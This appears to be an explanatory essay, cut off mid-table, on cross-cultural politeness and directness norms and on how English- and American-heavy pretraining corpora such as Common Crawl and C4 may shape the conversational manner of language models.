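# English-Language Internet Text and the Conversational Norms of AI Models Across Cultures

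## Conversational norms and how a language model acquires them

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. Much of that text is English, and a good deal of the English is American. People around the world use these models to draft apologies, turn down invitations and ask favours, and communities differ on how to do these things well. Researchers ask whether the models have learned conversational norms that suit some communities better than others, and whether the English in their training data is the reason.

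At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may wave away the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." A Persian speaker recognises this as taarof, a system of ritual courtesy in which what people say often differs from what they mean, and insists on paying. A foreigner may take the offer literally and thank the driver. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-play scenes built around such rituals and reports that language models often make the foreigner's mistake. In one scene, a professor points a student to the bigger and better chair. Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, played the student and answered "Thank you, professor" with a slight bow. An Iranian student would have urged the professor to sit there instead. The model's reply isn't rude, so a reader who didn't know the custom would see no error.

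### Norms, speech acts and face

A conversational norm is a community's shared expectation about how to say something to a particular person, such as how to refuse a superior or how often to decline a second helping. The community need not be a whole country or all the speakers of a language. Americans often avoid "please", particularly where one person has power over the other, while the British use it routinely to be polite, according to the research that *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews. British students defer to their lecturers, while Australian students treat theirs as social peers. "English" is therefore too broad a label for the conversational norms a model might have absorbed.

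Conversational norms mostly govern speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as requesting, refusing, apologising or complimenting. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the literal words from the act a speaker performs with them, and both from the effect on the listener. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) describes a common kind of misunderstanding in which the listener hears every word correctly but mistakes what the speaker is doing with them. When this happens because two communities have different conventions, linguists call it pragmatic failure. The driver's words, for example, are an offer, but between Persian speakers the act is a courtesy that calls for a refusal.

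Directness is how openly an utterance states what the speaker wants or thinks. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, observes that "Get the notes for me" is an acceptable request in some cultures, while others require something like "Could I borrow the notes from you?" How rude a direct request sounds therefore depends on the norms of the culture.

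Most researchers explain why people bother with the longer version by starting from face, the public self-image that people in conversation try to protect, both their own and each other's. The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the idea into social science. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson then divided it into positive face, the wish for others to like and approve of what one wants, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. Brown and Levinson argue that much ordinary talk threatens one or the other. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and an apology damages the speaker's own positive face. Even an offer threatens face, because the other person must accept or reject a debt. On this view, the passenger who thanks the driver and leaves has taken on a debt that the ritual was supposed to let both of them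 avoid.

### Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness

In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) studied three unrelated languages in detail and found striking parallels in how their speakers build polite sentences. They proposed a universal model to explain these parallels, and reissued the work with a new introduction as *Politeness* (1987). Much of the research on language models and politeness still uses their vocabulary.

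In the model, a speaker who is about to threaten someone's face has five options, which the table lists from most to least threatening. The dish-washing examples come from Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, and the bus-fare example comes from *social interaction and face*, an eLanguages student exercise about someone stranded at a bus stop without money.

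| Strategy | Getting the dishes washed | Getting the bus fare |
|---|---|---|
| Bald statement | "Wash the dishes" | "Give me some money!" |
| Open request with positive politeness | "How about washing the dishes for us?" | "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow" |
| Open request with negative politeness | "Could you do the dishes?" | "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money" |
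| Hint ("off record") | "I wonder if we have any clean dishes" | "Oh no, I'm out of cash" |
| Silence | Say nothing | Walk home |

Positive politeness shows liking or solidarity, through praise, interest or a word like "pal". Negative politeness reduces the imposition, through hedges, apologies and indirect requests. The word "negative" refers to negative face, not to a lack of politeness. Brown and Levinson rank negative politeness as the safer of the two because, as Dimitrova-Galaczi explains, positive politeness assumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. A hint is safer still because the speaker can deny having asked for anything.

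Convention complicates the ranking. "Could you do the dishes?" is literally a question about ability, but English speakers understand it as a request. eLanguages notes that an indirect form counts as an open request once it has become fully conventional. Anyone judging a language's directness from wording alone therefore has to know which indirect forms have become conventional in that language.

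How does a speaker choose a row? Brown and Levinson's answer is a sum:

*W*ₓ = *D*(*S*, *H*) + *P*(*H*, *S*) + *R*ₓ

Here *W*ₓ is the weight of the act *x*, *D* is the social distance between speaker *S* and hearer *H*, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R*ₓ is how much of an imposition the speaker's culture considers the act. The heavier the act, the further down the table the speaker should go. Brown and Levinson offer the sum as an approximation.

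Suppose a writer wants someone to read a ten-page draft by tomorrow morning, and each term is scored from 0 to 5 (the numbers are only illustrative). The imposition is 3 whoever gets the request. A close friend is at distance 1 and has no power over the writer, so the weight is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. Positive politeness is enough, and the writer can say, "You're so good at this, have a look at my draft tonight?" The writer's boss is at distance 3 with power 4, so the weight is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. The writer apologises for the short notice and asks whether the boss might possibly have a moment, or perhaps doesn't ask at all. If the boss asks the writer for the same favour, the power term falls to 0 and the weight to 6, so the boss may word the request very differently.

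Culture can affect every term in the sum. In an office where everyone treats the boss as nearly an equal, distance and power might each be 1, for a total of 5, and the elaborate apology would sound stiff or even sarcastic. Hearers can also infer from a heavily hedged request that the speaker regards them as distant or dangerous. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, worry that language models will prompt the same inference. A system that writes "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" where a colleague would begin "I love your creativity here" may strike the user as cold, even if its advice is sound.

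### Honorifics and context

Some languages make the speaker mark the relationship even when there is no threat to soften. Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Bengali all have honorifics, which are words or grammatical forms that mark respect or social distance. Dimitrova-Galaczi cites the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example of the sentence "Today is Saturday", which in Japanese can end in *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, in rising order of politeness. Each ending implies a different relationship between speaker and listener, and none is neutral. Telling someone what day it is imposes on nobody, so Brown and Levinson's formula should give it almost no weight, yet the speaker still has to choose. Specialists in Japanese have made this a main objection to the theory. A model writing Japanese faces the same choice in sentence after sentence, even where an English reply would reveal nothing about the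 relationship.

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall drew a different contrast, based on how much people put into words. *Understanding Cultural Differences* reproduces his 1976 definition, in which a high-context message is one where most of the information is already in the person and very little is in the explicit part of the message, and a low-context message is the reverse. For example, twins who grew up together can get by on half a sentence, while two lawyers in a courtroom spell everything out. Hall placed whole cultures on a scale between these poles, with Japanese, Arab and Mediterranean peoples towards the high end. Later researchers have found this ranking hard to support with data, but the distinction is still useful here. Taarof is high-context communication, since the driver's words do not include the instruction to refuse the offer. A typed exchange with a language model lacks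 most of the context that twins rely on. The model has no shared past with a new user and cannot see their face, so it has to infer the context from the words, or from what it learned in training about people who write such words.

### Where norms can enter a model

That learning starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model has learned statistical patterns in what follows what, including how people tend to respond to an offer.

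If nine out of ten replies to an offer of coffee in a corpus are a grateful yes and one is a polite first refusal, a model that predicts well will, without other context, give the grateful yes a probability of about 0.9. But the prediction depends on all the preceding text, so a mention of Iran ought to shift the odds if people in passages set in Iran usually refuse first and the corpus holds enough of those passages for the model to learn the pattern. A model trained on a small share of Persian conversation will therefore not necessarily default to American manners. That depends on whether there is enough Persian conversation to learn from and whether the user's words prompt the model to draw on it.

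Before training a model, developers remove duplicates, spam and abuse from the text they collect, and many also score pages for quality. These filters can affect which conversational norms the model learns. A filter that favours pages resembling encyclopaedia articles, for example, would keep exposition and discard casual conversation, where people do a lot of their thanking, teasing and refusing.

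Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent style of its own. Given part of a forum quarrel or a letter of condolence, it writes more of the same. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, any collection of language contains conversational conventions, so a model with enough data has access to them, but which ones appear in its output depends crucially on what developers do next. In this next stage, called post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on example dialogues and on human or AI preferences.

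The model learns how an assistant replies by imitating the example dialogues. According to the same column, which gives no count, most collections of this kind in other languages are rather literal machine translations, almost always from North American English. A literal translation can change how polite a message sounds. In *Comparing Styles across Languages*, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score politeness and gave it English and Chinese versions of a message of the sort that Wikipedia editors send one another, which thanks the reader and asks them to please stop editing as soon as possible. The model rated the English polite and the Chinese rude. A bilingual speaker they consulted agreed that the request sounds more aggressive in Chinese, where people do not normally give a stranger such harsh, direct instructions. Example dialogues translated like this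 would teach a model to follow American norms of politeness when writing Chinese, and adding more Chinese text translated the same way would not help.

Preference data are records of which of several replies a rater liked best. Developers use them to make the favoured kind of reply more likely. If raters from one community mark down replies that decline an offer because they find them unhelpful, the model will learn to decline fewer offers, and it may do the same with users those raters never considered.

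Developers also write rules for how the assistant should behave. These rules reach the model through the examples, the instructions that raters follow, or a second model that grades replies against them. A columnist in Communications of the ACM writes that almost everyone in almost every culture would accept principles like "Be honest, but mindful of the other person's feelings," but that cultures differ in how they reconcile such principles when they conflict.

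The last influence on a model's norms comes after training, from the prompt language, which is the language the user writes in. The model takes it as a cue to which patterns apply. All five models that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested followed taarof more often when the same scenes were presented in Persian instead of English.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Models talk like Americans because they learned from the American internet" is one sentence, but it contains three claims.

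One claim is that the training text is skewed. The evidence comes from examining corpora, and whether a corpus counts as skewed depends on the population it is compared with. A corpus is representative to the extent that its make-up matches that of a stated target population, so one that represents web users fairly well may represent the world's speakers badly. Counting the languages in a corpus is also not enough to show whose conversational norms it reflects, because an English page may come from Lagos or Delhi, and a Persian page may be a translated manual with no conversation in it.

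Another claim is that models' conversational manner is skewed. To show this, researchers have to compare what models write with what members of a given community say or accept as appropriate. Many now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, which raises the question of whose norms the judge applies. A model trained on a lopsided corpus could still pass such a comparison if it had learned the less common patterns well enough and the prompt evoked them.

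The remaining claim is that the skewed text causes the skewed manner, and writers tend to claim more here than their evidence supports. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that models handled taarof best in scenes involving a gift. They suggest that this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first, so the pattern probably appears more often in the training data. That is plausible, but they did not examine any training data. Zhao and Hawkins found that models differ in how they weigh kindness against information when not told which to favour. They suggest that the companies' training objectives and alignment procedures may be responsible, but they did not test this. Even a model trained on a perfectly balanced corpus could acquire an American manner from raters' tastes, translated dialogues or a developer's idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.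 To separate these causes, researchers have to change the text while holding the rest of the training fixed, or compare a base model with the assistant made from it to see at which stage the manner appears.

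## How politeness and directness differ between human communities

Judging whether a model sounds too blunt for Japanese users, or too effusive for Germans, requires knowing how Japanese people and Germans talk. Linguists have studied this systematically since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at how people make requests.

### How people in different languages ask for things

In 1982 Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain planned a comparison of requests and apologies across languages. It grew into the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP), and Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published its main results in 1989 as *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*. The researchers needed speakers of each language to make the same request in the same circumstances, which rarely happens in recordings of everyday conversation. They therefore used a discourse completion task, a questionnaire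 that describes a scene and gives a dialogue with one line missing for the respondent to write.

The questionnaire had sixteen scenes, eight for requests and eight for apologies. In one, a student asks a roommate to clean up the kitchen the roommate left in a mess the night before. In others, a policeman asks a driver to move her car, and a professor asks a student to give a talk a week early. The scenes differ in how well the two people know each other and which has power over the other. Team members translated the questionnaire and gave it to university students, and native speakers coded the answers.

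The coder first isolates the head act, the words that would still be a request on their own. In "Excuse me, could you clean up the kitchen? I've got people coming," the head act is "could you clean up the kitchen?" The coder then puts the head act in one of nine categories, shown here with examples for the kitchen scene. According to Indiana University's *Requests*, the categories fall into three levels based on how much the hearer has to infer.

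| Level | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Imperative | "Clean up the kitchen." |
| Direct | Naming the act | "I'm asking you to clean up the kitchen." |
| Direct | Naming the act, with a hedge | "I'd like to ask you to clean up the kitchen." |
| Direct | Obligation | "You'll have to clean up the kitchen." |
| Direct | Want | "I want you to clean up the kitchen." |
| Conventionally indirect | Suggestion | "How about cleaning up the kitchen?" |
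| Conventionally indirect | Question about ability or willingness | "Could you clean up the kitchen?" |
| Hint | Strong hint | "You left the kitchen in a mess." |
| Hint | Mild hint | "I've got people coming over tonight." |

The project collected data on American, British and Australian English, Canadian French, Danish, German, Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish. Its best-known comparison of directness covers five of these. Argentinian Spanish speakers made the most direct requests, followed by Hebrew speakers, then Canadian French and German speakers, with Australian English speakers the least direct. About 90% of the Australian requests were indirect, according to *Australian English Requests*, a page from CARLA, a language-teaching centre in Minnesota.

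The five groups also shared a preference for conventionally indirect requests, such as "could you". Even speakers of Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish chose them more than half the time, according to the summary in *request strategies across languages* (2013). Santoro and Porcellato (2020), in *Língua, cultura e cognição*, found the same preference when they put eight scenes to speakers of Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Argentinian Spanish and German. They also note that some of the original CCSARP scenes drew similar wording in every language. So these communities mostly share a default, and differ in how readily they depart from it and with whom.

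The English in that five-way ranking is Australian, so evidence on American norms has to come from other studies. Tatton (2008), in *Could You, Perhaps, Pretty Please?*, reviewed four questionnaire studies of requests and found that native English speakers used direct forms less than 13% of the time in each. In one of the four, by Zohreh Eslamirasekh, North Americans made direct requests in 12% of cases and Persian speakers in 70%.

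### Why "English is direct" is false as a general statement

That Persian figure is surprising given the taxi driver who waves away his fare. Eslamirasekh attributes it to positive politeness. Among people who regard each other as part of one group, a plain request shows confidence that the other person will want to help. In *Taarof in Iranian speech etiquette*, Ahmadi Beni (2022) also finds that Iranians help, advise and ask about private life without waiting for an invitation, and judges that positive politeness dominates in Persian even more than in Russian. Yet the same speakers, who make requests more directly than Americans, are far less direct than Americans in other speech acts. They turn down food they want, and avoid pressing their own opinion even when they disagree.

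Anna Wierzbicka made a related argument about Polish in *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts* (1985). In one example, a Polish host in Australia offers a distinguished guest a seat of honour with the words "Mrs Vanessa! Please! Sit! Sit!" The host means to be warm, but to Australians the bare imperative sounds like something one says to a dog. Wierzbicka argues that English speakers phrase offers and requests as questions because they prize personal autonomy, and that some theorists had mistaken this English custom for a universal rule of politeness. Her evidence is mostly examples and her intuition as a bilingual. Ogiermann later tested the argument in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, using a questionnaire in English, German, Polish and Russian. Santoro and Porcellato report that the Poles and Russians were more direct than the British and Germans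 and often used the imperative. Ogiermann concluded that Poles and Russians find direct requests less threatening to the hearer's freedom.

Germans look indirect in that comparison but direct when compared with English speakers alone, a pairing House has studied for much of her career. She draws on questionnaires and role plays to describe German speakers as tending to be more direct and explicit than English speakers, more focused on content than on the person addressed, and more likely to choose their own words where English speakers use a set formula. She and Kasper extended the comparison to complaints, using an eight-step scale of directness for telling someone that they have stained a borrowed blouse. Ruytenbeek, in the handbook entry *Indirectness*, points out that House and Kasper rank "You are really mean" as more direct than "You have ruined my blouse", although only the second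 mentions the blouse. Their scale mixes how clear a complaint is with how insulting it is, so a group could score as more direct just by being ruder.

English speakers are closer to the direct end of the range when they refuse something. Leslie Beebe and colleagues (1990) gave Japanese and American respondents a discourse completion task in which they turned down invitations, offers, suggestions and requests. Americans typically began warmly ("I'd love to") and then gave a specific reason. Japanese respondents gave vaguer reasons, and changed their wording more according to whether they were refusing someone above or below them. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports more apologies and polite request forms from Japanese employees than from American ones in emails written to a superior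 without AI help.

If a model made requests, accepted offers and refused as an educated American would, an Iranian might find its requests stiff and its acceptance of offers too quick. A German might find the same requests padded, and a Japanese manager might find its refusals abrupt. Describing a model only as "too direct" or "too indirect" is therefore incomplete without the speech act and the community used for comparison, because changing either can reverse the judgment.

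Directness and politeness are also distinct. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka asked speakers of English and Hebrew to judge how direct and how polite requests were. In both languages, they judged conventionally indirect requests the most polite, ahead of hints, which are more indirect. Ruytenbeek cites several later studies that also did not find politeness rising steadily with indirectness, and suggests that hearers may resent having to work hard to recognize a request. Stadler, writing from a German perspective in *Conventionalization, expectation, politeness and pragmatic impact*, also considers it a mistake to equate the two across all cultures. The Australians, the least direct group in the CCSARP ranking, were therefore not necessarily the most polite.

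### Japanese politeness and social position

Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued in the late 1980s that treating politeness as a choice among strategies, as all these studies do, misdescribes Japanese. Matsumoto's best-known example is *doozo yoroshiku onegaishimasu* (roughly "please treat me well"), which people say when they are introduced. On Brown and Levinson's account it is an imposition, because the speaker asks a stranger for an open-ended favour with no apology or hedge, but Japanese listeners find it entirely polite. Matsumoto argues that the speaker is acknowledging a place in a relationship, and that showing dependence on someone honours them. On this view, people protect their position relative to others more than their freedom from intrusion.

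Ide added a distinction between volition, where a speaker chooses wording to achieve something, and discernment (*wakimae*), where the speaker uses the form that the situation requires. Honorifics belong mainly to discernment. A student who uses an honorific verb when speaking of a professor is following a rule, much as an English speaker matches a verb to its subject, and is not considered tactful for it. In a survey by Beverly Hill, Ide and others (1986), students in Japan and the United States said which wordings they would use to borrow a pen from various people. The Japanese students agreed closely on which form to use with each person. The Americans' answers varied more, though they too reserved their more elaborate wordings for more socially distant people.

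Defenders of Brown and Levinson have two replies. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato (2004) argue that the theory does predict a respectful form when someone tells a superior that it is Saturday, because the superior's power and distance keep the sum of distance, power and imposition high. This explanation requires treating a remark about the day of the week as a threat to someone's face. The other reply is that Japanese speakers have more choice than Ide allows. Barbara Pizziconi (2003) argues that they use honorifics strategically as well as by rule. In Haruko Cook's recordings of families, parents who normally use plain forms with their children switch briefly to the polite *-masu* ending while serving food or correcting behaviour, even though their social position has not changed.

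The second reply seems right about how people use the forms, but the languages still differ. A Japanese speaker can bend the rule only because everyone knows it. An English-based scale that counts hedges and indirect questions would miss the choice of ending. In Iran, too, age and rank decide who goes through a doorway first, before anyone speaks. Ahmadi Beni explains that a younger man asks an older one to go first, and the older man does so with a slight bow. A subordinate does the same for a boss.

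### Country scales: Hall and Hofstede

Two schemes seem to reduce these differences to one number per country. One is Hall's scale from high-context to low-context cultures. *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (Cardon, 2008) reviewed 224 articles from business and technical communication journals and found that Hall's theory was the one most cited in articles on intercultural communication. Few of the claims based on it had been tested, and the tested claims often failed, especially those about directness. Hall had never explained how he ranked the cultures.

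The request studies also suggest that a country's place on Hall's scale does not show how direct its speakers are. Textbooks that use the scale put Germans near the low-context end and Latin Americans well above them, yet in the CCSARP data Argentinians made more direct requests than Germans did. Hall can fairly be defended on the grounds that context and directness are different things, since a bare "Salt!" between siblings is both direct and high-context.

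The other scheme comes from Geert Hofstede, who analysed some 117,000 questionnaires completed by IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. He scored each country on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (the extent to which people accept unequal power). Brendan McSweeney's critique (2002) objects to generalising from IBM employees to whole nations. Fifteen countries had fewer than 200 respondents, and the two rounds of the survey in Pakistan had only 37 and 70. Hofstede had to assume that IBM staff differed between countries only in national culture, and that each nation has a single culture which a few dozen office workers can reveal. Hofstede replied that he needed matched samples more than large ones, and that later surveys of other groups supported his scores.

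Even if Hofstede is right about that, we can learn little about conversation from his scores, because his questionnaire was mainly about work. One item used to measure power distance comes close, since it covers how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, but it doesn't cover what they say when they do disagree. A country's score is also an average, so it can't be used to predict how a particular nurse in Lahore would refuse a particular consultant. A researcher could use Hall's or Hofstede's scale to decide which communities to compare, but neither is a suitable standard for grading a model's manners.

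### Variation within countries and among Englishes

Averages also hide differences between speakers of the same language. Márquez Reiter found in *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish* that Uruguayans' requests are more tentative than Spaniards', with more softening words and more explanation. People in both countries were more indirect with strangers. *Language and Dialectal Variation in Request Structures* (Ariail, 2015) treats Southern American English as a variety with its own request habits, so even "American" may be too broad a category.

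English varies even more widely, since many of its speakers live in countries where people also use other languages every day. In Nigeria, a bystander who sees someone trip will say "sorry" to express sympathy, which a British visitor may mistake for an apology. Nigerians also say "sir" or "ma" where an American would use a first name. Indian office letters put "kindly" before an imperative, as in "Kindly send the documents", which is meant to be polite but can strike an American as curt. A CCSARP coder would class this request as an imperative, the most direct category, despite the writer's polite intent. In informal Singapore English, "can or not?" turns a request into a yes-or-no question, which outsiders may hear as a challenge. The particle *lah* can soften a command or show impatience, depending on the tone.

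Researchers have studied these Englishes less than British, American and Australian speech, and the whole field is similarly uneven. Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, noted that the CCSARP concentrated on Western languages. Santoro and Porcellato observe that most studies since then have compared only two languages, often including English. Linguists therefore know a fair amount about how various communities differ from English speakers, but much less about how, say, Persian speakers differ from Hindi speakers.

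### Questionnaires and recorded talk

Nearly all the percentages so far come from people writing down what they would say, which can differ from what they do say. The best figures for comparing the two are for English. Ilka Flöck (2016) collected 260 American and 260 British requests from natural conversation, and the same numbers by questionnaire. *How common are indirect requests in English?* (Trott, 2022) reports that 97% of the American requests and 96% of the British ones in the questionnaires avoided the imperative, compared with about 47% and 54% in natural conversation.

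These numbers aren't directly comparable with the CCSARP's. Flöck's percentages, as Trott gives them, count anything other than an imperative as indirect, so "I need a ride" is indirect here but direct in the nine-category scheme. That definition can't explain the drop in indirectness from written to spoken requests, though, because it applies to both. The drop may partly reflect what people were asking for. Trott suggests that recorded conversations may contain mostly requests to friends and family, where "pass me that" is normal. In a study of 200 spontaneous American requests for favours, 79% avoided the imperative, which fits this explanation because favours are larger things to ask.

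Tatton suspects that people with time to think write what they believe they ought to say. Santoro and Porcellato agree but consider this useful, because what people think they ought to say is close to a conversational norm. On that reading, the questionnaires are decent evidence about norms but poor evidence about behaviour. A model's written requests will seem absurdly indirect next to recorded kitchen talk, but so would ordinary Americans' questionnaire answers, so a comparison between humans and models needs to give both the same task.

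The questionnaire may also distort the norm for some communities. Rose followed up the work on Japanese in 1994 by giving Japanese and American students two versions of the task. When the students had to write a line, the Japanese were more direct than the Americans, contrary to the rest of the literature. But the Japanese chose hinting or saying nothing more often than the Americans when a list included those options. The written version led respondents to say something even in scenes where a Japanese speaker would have kept quiet.

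## Whose text is in the training data

Many developers build their pretraining corpora from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb and several other well-known corpora are filtered versions of it. Common Crawl's October 2026 release alone holds 2.16 billion pages.

### How much of it is English

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, report that 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages are in English and 5.6% in Chinese. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which introduces a dataset for Indian languages, puts English at around 46%, Hindi at 0.2% and all Indian languages together at about 1%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

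These are shares of pages, not of words. According to Common Crawl, a program called Compact Language Detector 2 labels each page with its main language, so an English login page counts as much as a long Hindi essay. The crawler may also tilt the sample toward English. Common Crawl says its crawler uses a header to request English content, so a site with both Persian and English versions may return the English one.

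Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, writes that Common Crawl's dataset should be representative of the open web, but estimates of the web's mix of languages differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only 20% of web pages are in English, with 19% in Chinese and 3.8% in Hindi. Part of the gap arises because W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, and OBDILCI estimates that a multilingual site has pages in five languages on average. Common Crawl's English share of 42% is slightly below the W3Techs figure but about twice OBDILCI's, and its Hindi share is about a nineteenth of OBDILCI's estimate.

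Developers have often trained on data with a far higher share of English than Common Crawl. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) collects published figures for some older models, including about 93% English for OpenAI's GPT-3, 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training data. One of OpenAI's filters kept pages that resembled other corpora, and the remaining 40% of the data included English Wikipedia and two collections of books. OpenAI's choices roughly doubled the English share, so the web's own imbalance explains only part of the imbalance in GPT-3's data.

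Some newer models use a different mix of languages. Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, took about 40% of its pretraining data from languages other than English. For other models, outsiders have had no figures. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues complained in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Researchers studying training data have mostly had to use open corpora like C4 instead.

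### Comparing text with speakers

To compare a corpus with a population of speakers instead of with the web, one can use a representation ratio:

*R* = share of the text in a language ÷ share of the target population who speak it

A ratio of 1 means a language's share of pages equals its speakers' share of the world's population, 2 means it is twice as large, and 0.5 means it is half as large. The table gives one ratio for native speakers and one for all speakers, because the result depends on who counts as a speaker. Wilson and colleagues give the page shares and the all-speaker population shares for English and Chinese, and *Chitrakshara* gives the page share for Hindi. The other population shares are rough estimates, based on about 390 million native speakers of English, 990 million of Mandarin and 345 million of Hindi, and 610 million Hindi speakers in all.

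| Language | Share of pages | Native speakers | Ratio | All speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 4.8% | 8.8 | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Mandarin | 5.6% | 12.1% | 0.46 | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 4.2% | 0.05 | 7.4% | 0.03 |

Counting second-language speakers cuts the ratio for English by almost three-quarters, but English is still well ahead. It has very roughly 190 times as many pages per native speaker as Hindi, or 80 times as many per speaker overall. English's 93% share of GPT-3's training text would give it a ratio of 5 even if all speakers were counted.

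The "all speakers" ratios need a small correction because people who speak two languages count twice. OBDILCI calculates 1.44 first and second languages per person, using figures for 2024 from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. The population shares for all languages would therefore add up to 144%, while the page shares add up to 100%. Multiplying each ratio by 1.44 corrects for this and gives about 3.3 for English, 0.56 for Mandarin and 0.04 for Hindi. Mandarin's true ratio is a little lower because the Chinese page count also includes pages by people who write standard Chinese but speak Cantonese or another variety at home.

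Hindi speakers may be better represented in the data than a low ratio for Hindi suggests, because many of them write online in English. Researchers have to examine the English portion to see how much of it comes from these writers.

### Where English pages come from

Dodge and colleagues tried to find out where the text in C4 came from. Google made this dataset of 365 million documents by filtering the English pages in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The researchers looked up the server's country for a random sample of 175,000 web addresses, and 51.3% of the servers were in the United States. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, there were 340 on servers in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although these four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States.

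The Nigerian figure amounts to fewer than 30 pages in the whole sample. Nigeria has around 125 million English speakers and the United States around 300 million, so counting pages by server location makes an American about 1,400 times as well represented as a Nigerian. That ratio can't be right, because a server's location is weak evidence of the writer's location. Dodge and colleagues point out that many sites rent space in foreign data centres, and that internet providers keep copies of pages in several countries. A Lagos newspaper with a server in Virginia, for example, counts as American. The study shows that C4 is far from an even sample of the world's English, but it doesn't establish how uneven the sample is.

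Web addresses are another incomplete clue. In a Common Crawl release from early 2025, 42% of addresses were under country domains such as .uk or .in, while 55% were under generic ones such as .com. Common Crawl notes that it cannot assign .com or .net to a region. A few domains identify the writer's institution. C4 has about 34 million words and punctuation marks from .mil, which only the US military uses, and 1.2 million from the British Ministry of Defence's domain.

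Some English pages may have been written in another language and then translated. The largest source in C4 is Google's patent site, which machine-translates patents from around the world. Up to roughly a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Patents have little to do with politeness, but they show that text labeled as English doesn't always have an English-speaking author.

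### What filters remove

C4 contains only a small part of the English text in its source. It kept 156 billion of the 1.4 trillion English tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in the April 2019 snapshot, or 11%. Among other filters, Google removed every line with fewer than three words or without closing punctuation, and every document with fewer than five sentences. These rules are good at removing menus and buttons, but they also delete "Thank you!" and "No, thanks" when these stand on their own line, as they often would in a forum thread or chat transcript. Dodge and colleagues did not measure that loss, so its size is unknown.

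Dodge and colleagues measured whose writing one of C4's filters removed. The filter dropped any document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, which someone had compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues classified the documents with a model that sorts English into four groups. Other researchers had trained that model on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The filter removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

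Most of the documents removed for containing rude words were not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 of them, only 31% fell into groups of documents that were largely sexual, while other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues also point out that rude words can be friendly, and that the same word can be an insult from one speaker and not from another. A list of rude words would also catch swearing among friends, which Brown and Levinson's framework would treat as a claim to closeness.

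The blocklist still explains only a small part of the imbalance. After filtering, the model classed 0.07% of C4's documents as African American English and 97.8% as White-aligned. Given the removal rate, the African American English share would have been only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Either this variety was already very rare in pages that passed the other filters, or the model, which was trained on tweets, fails to recognise it in longer, more formal writing. Both could be true, since many people who speak African American English at home write standard English on websites.

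### American and British forms in the training text

Nayeem and Rafiei used spelling and vocabulary, so they didn't have to guess a page's location. They compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, of which 1,538 differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and 275 in vocabulary (*elevator* and *lift*). For each pair, they counted how often both forms appear in a corpus and calculated the percentage of those uses that were American.

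They applied this to six corpora that developers use for pretraining. They also scored a sample of 10,000 documents from each corpus with DiAlign, a broader measure of regional style that covers grammar and phrasing as well. The table shows the American percentage on each measure.

| Corpus | Main content | Spelling | Vocabulary | DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
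| Wikipedia | Encyclopaedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | Web pages | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
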